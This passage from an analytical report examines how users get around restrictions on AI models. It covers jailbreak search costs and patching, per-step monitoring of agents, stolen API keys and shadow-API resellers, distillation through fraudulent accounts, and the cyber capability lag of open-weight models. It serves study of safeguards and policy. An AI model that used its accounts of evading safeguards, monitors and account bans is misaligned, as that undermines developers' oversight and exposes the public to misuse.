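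Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Platforms can remove millions of accounts with only a modest fall in the number of children who have one, because a child may have several accounts or open a new one after losing another.

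About 13% of the children had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, for example by watching videos while logged out. The other 3% had used none of the platforms in the previous four weeks. By this measure, roughly three-quarters of those who lost their accounts carried on, so s in the formula was about 0.77. But logged-out use may do less harm (one child complained that viewing as a guest was "limited"), so r may have been well below 1.

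Most children who had accounts before the ban kept them. When asked why they still had an account, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% that their account listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% that a check had got their age wrong. Only 7% said they had used a VPN. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that platforms sometimes let children repeat the same age check until they passed. In its first months, the ban failed mainly because b was low. The survey is weak evidence of how many children would use VPNs if the platforms checked everyone properly.

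Children also used some other services more. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. eSafety can't tell whether the ban caused these shifts, because the survey had no comparison group and children's habits change anyway. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If this continues, some children may be at greater risk on the platforms than before, because no adult is supervising them.

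*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers' compliance with the ban depended on what their peers did. About one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, but teenagers wanted about two-thirds of their peers to comply before they would do so themselves. A revised version reports that compliance had fallen to about 5% two months later. Teenagers also thought that those who complied were less popular.

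In the tobacco studies, imitation could help a restriction, because smokers who quit might lead their friends to quit. It worked against the Australian ban, because a teenager who leaves Snapchat while his friends stay loses touch with them. One reason not to apply the Australian figures directly to AI is that a person gains little from using the same chatbot as his friends. He therefore has less reason to regain access to a particular model, and less reason to give up AI because others have.

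### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban to study programmers, many of whom had begun to rely on ChatGPT. The paper used daily records of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare those in Italy with those in other European countries.

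The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two days, but the researchers found no effect after that. Searches for VPNs rose by about 52 percentage points relative to a synthetic control. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides its users' locations, rose by 9.4 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that the programmers probably recovered because they found ways around the ban.

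That is plausible but unproven, because the search and Tor figures cover everyone in Italy and the researchers did not observe which programmers got back into ChatGPT. Some may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which remained available throughout, according to the researchers' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Others may have gone back to working without AI. The size of the initial drop is also hard to interpret as a measure of ChatGPT's value, since programmers probably spent some of the lost time looking for a way round the ban.

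*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of software developers, found a smaller immediate effect, an 8.7% fall in productivity. It also reports that Italian searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. This makes it more likely that the ban caused the increase in searches, and suggests that many people had wanted a VPN only to reach ChatGPT.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

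The US order of 12 June 2026 blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much more completely than Italy had blocked ChatGPT. Its ban on foreign nationals covered those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the jailbreak behind it was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

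Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough to comply, because an American firm may hold the account while its foreign employees send the requests, sometimes through an internal tool that forwards them automatically. US export rules can treat giving a foreign employee access as an export, even if the employee works in the United States, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic therefore shut off access for Americans too, although the order did not cover them.

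Access came back in stages. Selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 in late June, while international partners had to wait. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July only on Anthropic's own platforms, such as its API and its coding tool Claude Code. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

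Customers had several substitutes during those 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the easiest switch was to an older Claude. Rivals' models were also available, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out that same week. Anthropic issued its statement on the evening of the order, too early to know where customers went.

Even with good usage figures, a surge in the use of GLM-5.2 that week would be weak evidence of displacement, because a new model attracts users anyway. A better test would be whether people who left Fable 5 on 12 June came back after 1 July, much as Italian interest in VPNs faded when ChatGPT returned. Some customers probably put off their work for three weeks instead of switching to a substitute, which would be displacement in time.

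### Bystanders and targets

Many of the people affected in these cases were not the intended targets. The American laws were not meant to stop adults from watching pornography, Italy was not trying to stop programmers, and most of Fable 5's customers were doing ordinary work. Their behaviour shows how readily legitimate users switch when a good substitute is easy to get. The best figure, a switching share of about 80% of viewing time, is at the top of the range for young smokers, although the smoking estimate counts people rather than hours.

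This evidence is mainly about the side effects of restricting access to AI. A broad restriction sends many honest users elsewhere, and they may not all return. The evidence is much weaker for people who want to break into networks or build weapons, because they were too few to affect any of these totals. An attacker may be more determined than a pornography viewer, which would raise s. But he may also have more to fear from leaving traces and need a tool that few suppliers offer, and either would lower s.

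The British and Australian children are a closer comparison, because the restrictions were aimed at them. Some gave up quickly, and a few searched for hours. But they too differ from criminals, because neither country punishes children for getting around the rules, and the harm the rules are meant to prevent falls mostly on the children.

Users can get around a location-based block with a VPN, so the Italian and American evidence applies directly to AI companies that exclude whole countries. It has little bearing on trained refusals or classifiers, which apply wherever the user appears to be. To get past those, a user needs a jailbreak or a different model.

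The substitutes also differ in quality. One pornography site is much like another, so r was close to 1 for viewers who moved to XVideos. An attacker who wanted Mythos 5 in June 2026 could easily find other models, but by Anthropic's account none was as good at exploiting software flaws. A VPN would not have restored access during the two weeks when Anthropic switched the model off for customers everywhere.

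## Reaching a restricted model anyway: shared jailbreaks, resellers and stolen accounts

While a closed model is online, someone whose request it blocks can find a jailbreak or use somebody else's account instead of switching to a different model. He may then get the capability the developer withheld, which would put the relative harm r close to 1. But his requests still pass through the developer's servers, so the developer may notice them and shut him out again.

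### How hard jailbreaks are to find

Official testers measure safeguards by how long an expert takes to defeat them. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to extract answers about biological misuse from the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

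Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other forbidden requests much more easily. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The developer's investment in defences seemed to matter most.

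Attackers and defenders have since automated much of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a data-centre chip to look for jailbreaks in its own model. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

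A real attacker would probably have needed longer, because the institute's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and how the classifiers labelled each request as they sent it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures safeguards by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. To make these estimates, FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak methods and ran it on four models under the same conditions.

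| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyber requests alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (none found) |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute kept finding them within hours, probably because the attackers differed. FAR.AI's headline figures are based on a low-effort attacker, and on some models expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards therefore seem to hold up well against amateurs but much less well against specialists with inside information. A price of $14,000 would put off most casual users, but an organised criminal group could afford it.

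FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others. The least protected model would then determine whether he gets help, provided it is capable enough for his task. The leaderboard measures how cheaply an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5, but not whether Grok 4.5 is as useful to him as Fable 5. Trying more models also gives more developers a chance to catch him.

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to jailbreak. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI builds its fixed tests from attacks on older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four outside teams found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which used privileged information,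 found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them.

The same system card shows that Astra's safeguards also block more harmless requests from honest users. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

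Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, reported that attackers using prompt injection succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions to make a model act against its user's or developer's wishes. The figure can give a misleading impression of how weak safeguards are, because it does not measure how often someone can get help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

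### Short answers and long tasks

Someone who wants a single dangerous answer can rephrase his question until one version gets through, much as an underage smoker can try different shops until one sells to him. OpenAI reports that on a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cyber ones. Repeated attempts would get some requests past the monitoring, but they would also draw attention to the account.

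A monitor on an AI agent can prevent most long attacks even if it misses nearly every individual step, because the attacker has to get past it each time. If the monitor has a 1% chance of stopping each step, independently of the others, a 200-step break-in succeeds only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

However, the steps may not be independent, because a jailbreak that exploits something the monitor consistently misses may work at step 200 as well as at step 1. This makes the institute's jailbreaks for long tasks more worrying than its jailbreaks for single answers. OpenAI therefore counts an attack as successful only if it gets past all the safeguards and completes a task over hundreds of interactions.

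### One jailbreak, many users

Finding a jailbreak takes skill, but using someone else's may take almost none. If a group spends $14,000 to find one and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost is $14 per person, and all of them can get answers that none could have obtained alone. Expert hours and search costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, so they overstate how well a restriction works once the jailbreak has been shared.

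Public sharing already makes jailbreaks easier to find. FAR.AI found the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks on public forums and in code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. The expert who broke the UK institute's first system in ten minutes also used a publicly known weakness.

A closed model's developer can reverse this with one change to its own system, which stops the jailbreak working for everyone who had it. People who merely copied the jailbreak are unlikely to know how to repair it. Nobody can disable a jailbreak this way on a model that users have already downloaded. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10% of a set of cyber tasks with the best automatically discovered jailbreak before OpenAI added defences, and none afterwards. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, they produced no qualifying exploits.

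The benefit of patching depends on how quickly it happens and how soon someone finds the next jailbreak. Suppose working jailbreaks appear in public at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each lasts L years on average before the developer fixes it. The share of the time when at least one is available is then

1 − e^(−λL)

If ten jailbreaks appear each year and each lasts three months, at least one is available about 92% of the time. If the developer fixes each one within two weeks, the figure falls to 32%, and if it takes two days, to 5%. Making jailbreaks harder to find, so that fewer appear each year, has the same effect as fixing them sooner. These rates are invented, because the published tests measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and not how long it survives in circulation. OpenAI has a rapid-response team working around the clock, which should shorten that time, but we can't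 estimate by how much from that alone.

Sharing a jailbreak also shortens the time it works, because the developer's staff can read the same public forums and monitoring may pick up a burst of similar requests. Public jailbreaks therefore tend to help many casual users briefly, while a few skilled people may rely on private ones for much longer. In the harm-weighted version of the formula b(1 − s·r), those few could matter more than the many casual users.

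### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by making models refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbreaking them and grading their answers. One jailbreak reduced accuracy by up to 91%, while another did not affect it. The tests used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and the more capable ones did not lose less accuracy.

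Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The more capable models lost less. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest setting for reasoning before it answers, lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks. That extra reasoning may help explain why the two papers disagree about capability, since Llama 3.1 did not work through problems at similar length.

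The Claude results have limits too. The questions were harmless, and the models all came from one company. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would also not get past the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its public models, so users would not get an answer even if the jailbreak preserved its quality.

But jailbreaks that get past the defences also seem to reduce a model's capability only slightly. The UK institute found that answers obtained with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI turned off blocking to measure how much its best automated jailbreak impaired GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved 83.0% of the cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. For someone with a good jailbreak for a leading model, r is therefore probably close to 1. A poor jailbreak for an older model could give them a wrong answer that they can't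 recognise as wrong.

### Stolen keys

A user can pay someone who has already bypassed a model's safeguards and who also supplies the account. The best-documented supplier is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which sold access to AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network of three groups. "Creators" wrote software to get round AI services' safeguards. "Providers" adapted it and supplied it to buyers, often at several levels of service and price. "Users" then made the forbidden content, much of it non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The network had found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to AI services' customers, and it gave its buyers detailed instructions for producing illicit material.

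When a thief resells access through a stolen key, the key's owner is billed for the usage and comes under suspicion, because the requests appear under the owner's name. If the developer closes the account, it punishes the owner, while the thief can switch to another stolen key. But cancelling a key also cuts off everyone who was buying access through it, so a thief with many customers needs a steady supply of stolen keys.

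Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and sued ten unidentified people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court allowed it to seize a website essential to the operation. In an amended complaint in February 2025, Microsoft (2025) accused the defendants of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into the computers that run its service. The company named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States.

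Members of the network quickly began speculating online about who the defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails blaming members of the network, and Microsoft suspected that several came from other members. One sender alleged that a single relay for stolen access had more than 3,500 users, but may have had a reason to exaggerate.

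The reaction shows that the members were frightened and that the seizure disrupted their service. Microsoft takes it as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but gives no count of abusive requests before and after the seizure, so it is unclear how much misuse stopped. Customers could have moved to another seller, and a rival who accused the defendants may have hoped to take over their business.

### Unofficial resellers

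Many people who use an intermediary have no criminal purpose. Some live in a country the developer doesn't serve, and others can't afford the official price or can't use an accepted payment method. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 through the seller's own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose how they reach the model.

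The team began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API. Of these, 21 (nearly 23%) used at least one shadow API. The team then looked for the same web addresses in other code and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of the researchers behind those papers worked in places such as China, where some of the models were officially unavailable. Regional restrictions evidently failed to stop a substantial number of researchers. The study can't provide a switching share, however, because it leaves out researchers who gave up on the restricted models.

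Running such a service takes little technical skill. Eleven of the 17 ran on free software that manages keys, passes on requests and resells access. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly disclose who they were, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by publication.

The team then checked what three of the services supplied. It sent them carefully chosen questions and compared the pattern of answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Of 24 endpoints, each sold as access to a particular model, 11 failed the test and three others differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

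Fingerprinting can't prove which model gave an answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend the results to the other 14 services. The accuracy figures are harder to dismiss. A customer who paid for Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer medical questions got much less accurate answers, whatever the reason. The seller has an incentive to substitute a cheaper model, since most buyers have nothing to compare the answers with.

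The value of r therefore depends partly on whether customers can check what they receive. Someone who buys an exploit-writing service can test the exploit by running it. A novice following instructions for a laboratory procedure might not discover an error for weeks, and might never learn that the model was to blame. Fraud by resellers may therefore protect the public better against the novice than against the exploit buyer.

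When the seller substitutes a different model, the restriction on the original has held, although the customer thinks he has evaded it. He has been displaced to the substitute, which may be less safe. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of harmful answers, some endpoints scored below the official model and others scored nearly twice as high.

Chatbots marketed to criminals raise the same uncertainty. A seller may advertise an "uncensored" model as his own when he has only written a wrapper, a program that passes each request to somebody else's model, perhaps with a jailbreak attached. If that model is commercial, its developer can find and close the seller's account, which stops the product from working until he gets another, but a seller running an open-weight model on his own machine has no account to close. A count of criminal chatbots on sale would not show how many depended on restricted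 models, or how many separate models were behind the different names.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Intermediaries can also help a company build a substitute for a restricted model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

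Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three campaigns. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a developer looking at one account at a time might see nothing unusual. The requests were often innocuous too. One typical prompt, as Anthropic reconstructs it, is a request for help with data analysis, and its purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived.

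The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that spread traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In a few instances the details matched particular staff. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with all of them and supports US limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and outsiders can't examine its logs. Its count of the exchanges is probably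 more reliable than its claim that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on copying American models, because establishing that would require knowing how good their models would have been without the copying.

A stolen key gives access only until someone cancels it, but if the copying works, the new model keeps the copied ability even after the accounts are closed. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that the danger multiplies if their developers publish the weights. The campaigns it describes targeted general skills such as reasoning, coding and using tools, rather than answers about weapons, so blocking dangerous requests would not have stopped them. However, a model that is better at coding may also be better at writing malware.

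### How intermediaries differ from the older friend

A reseller is like the older friend who buys cigarettes for a minor, and stolen keys are like the cigarettes that young smokers in Massachusetts took from their parents. But the friend supplies a few people he knows, and may charge them nothing or keep a few cigarettes. A reseller can sell to thousands of strangers, so many AI users can get access without knowing anyone. That scale also makes the market vulnerable, because closing one large reseller could cut off thousands of users at once, while stopping one 19-year-old from buying cigarettes for minors would affect a handful of teenagers.

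A tobacconist loses control of a packet when he sells it, but an AI developer processes every request, so it can detect and stop resale long after it has approved the account. A reseller's GPT-5 also may not be genuine, whereas a friend's cigarette almost certainly is. These differences should make AI resellers easier to disrupt than the supply of cigarettes through friends, as long as the developer can find resellers faster than they open new accounts.

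A criminal would gain much more from taking over a vetted account than an ordinary one. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary safeguards let Astra complete only 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The criminal would not gain everything, because even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests that goes beyond the tier's purpose. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security or lose their special access.

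### What developers do about it, and who comes back

Identity checks make it more expensive to open false accounts. Anthropic found that people opening these accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification in those programmes. The company doesn't report how many false applications the tighter checks stopped.

Linking accounts addresses the resellers more directly. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A developer that recognises such a pattern can treat hundreds of accounts as one customer and close them together. Anthropic now shares technical signs of these campaigns with other developers and cloud companies, which should make it harder for a reseller to move the same operation elsewhere.

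Linking can also spare innocent users. If a company builds a product on OpenAI's API, all its customers' requests arrive through one account. The company can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. But the identifier is optional, and a dishonest reseller has no reason to supply it accurately.

OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account without banning it, by adding monitoring, restricting access to its most dangerous capabilities or asking the user to apply for trusted access. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests when an account appears to be high-risk. Unlike a ban, these limits let the developer keep observing a suspicious user, but the developer has to be confident that they work.

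Bans evidently don't put organised resellers out of business. Anthropic describes networks that replace each account the company closes with a new one. But bans may make it more expensive to stay in business. A reseller with 20,000 accounts that last 30 days on average has to open about 670 new ones a day to maintain its size. If better detection cuts their average life to three days, it has to open about 6,700 a day. Whether the reseller can keep going depends on how much each new account costs and how much it earns before it is banned.

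This is weak evidence about individual users. Anthropic describes networks that were large and persistent enough to attract an investigation, and they have customers to keep. To count the individuals who return after a ban, a developer would have to recognise the same person behind a new account, and it would miss those who hide best.

Information about the harm itself is also lacking. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals' use of AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and serious these harms are.

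## Open-weight models as a substitute

Someone who uses a jailbreak or a stolen account still sends requests to the developer, which may notice and cut him off. He can avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own machine, but that model will be weaker. How much a restriction hinders him depends on how much weaker the model is, how long he must wait for an open-weight model that is good enough, and how much it costs to run.

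Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The open-weight models' safeguards offered little protection, but these models were still much worse than the closed ones at long attacks.

### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model to do at least as well on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

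A model's lag is shortest on the day its weights come out. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93. If each new leader among open-weight models starts G months behind, and the next one arrives after T months, the average lag is

G + T/2

With G at 4 and T at 3, the lag starts at 4 months, reaches 7 just before the next release and averages 5.5. Someone who wants an open-weight match for a particular closed model will wait 4 to 7 months, depending on when in the cycle that model came out.

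The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which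 was five months older.

AISI also tested the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An intruder has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

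The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and to the older GPT-5.2 overall. US officials estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind at hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the same model further behind, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

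| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a network | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 months | US officials, in AsiaOne |
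| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days | Raschka |

### Why the estimates differ

A small difference in scores can change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If an evaluator finds that GLM-5.3 just reaches Mythos Preview's level, the lag is less than five months, from April to the end of August. If GLM-5.3 falls just short, the evaluator has to match it with an older model, perhaps Opus 4.6 from February, and the lag is six months or more. This could explain most of the disagreement about GLM-5.3, even if the evaluators found almost the same ability.

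The measured lag also depends on the test. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 range from four months on short tasks to almost seven on a long attack, so a combined score depends on how much of each it includes. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but British and American testers found it far below the leading models at hacking.

Evaluators count success differently even on the same test. In ExploitBench, a model has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it gets partial credit for partial progress. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran the test three times and credited the model with everything it achieved in any run, which is more generous than averaging the runs.

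Evaluators also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. That suits a study of what ordinary customers can get, but it omits Mythos Preview, the kind of model whose restriction needs evaluating. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would make the developers' true lead longer, but it wouldn't affect attackers, who couldn't use those models.

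These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the average lag on Epoch AI's index of general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI also warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

### What the best open-weight models can do

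In mid-2026, open-weight models were good at parts of an attack but rarely finished one. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security firm Irregular tested the model on short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but was less reliable. It completed none of the multi-stage attacks, often scouting the target or carrying out an early step, then failing to build on what it had gained.

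Kimi K3, released in July, got further on the same simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best publicly released closed models did so in six and seven. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that let it run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

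The open-weight model GLM-5.3 caught up with April's closed models on at least one important task. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed counts. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

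Chance could easily produce the difference between 50 and 56 successes, so it doesn't show which model is better. The low success rates also depend on the set-up. In the joint British and American test on the same benchmark, the leading models ran arbitrary code for about half the flaws. That test used different models and probably different settings, and a change in settings could widen or narrow the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

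Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that open-weight models are dangerous supports its case for restricting access. But the results are also awkward for Anthropic, because they show that within five months of it withholding its own model, anyone could download one nearly as good at writing exploits. Outside tests support parts of Anthropic's account, and AsiaOne reports that US officials also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is harder to check, because few outsiders can use that model.

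Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks that drew on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. It got into internal services through a compromised application, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that measure, open-weight models were about eight months behind on long attacks, a slightly longer lag than in the other estimates from 2026.

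Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 open-source code into which testers had inserted flaws. Its reviewers found that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect the change without working out why it is dangerous. That would not help an attacker much with a company's private software, which was not in the model's training data. However, Irregular has found the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the gap between them.

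### What the results imply for relative harm

These tests suggest very different values for the relative harm, r. Suppose an attacker in October 2026 wanted Mythos Preview to write a browser exploit. GLM-5.3's success rate was 50/56 of Mythos Preview's, so r is about 0.89. Now suppose another attacker wanted GPT-6 Astra to break into a whole network. Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical Irregular test, according to AsiaOne. Three out of 13 is about a quarter of that rate, so r is about 0.26.

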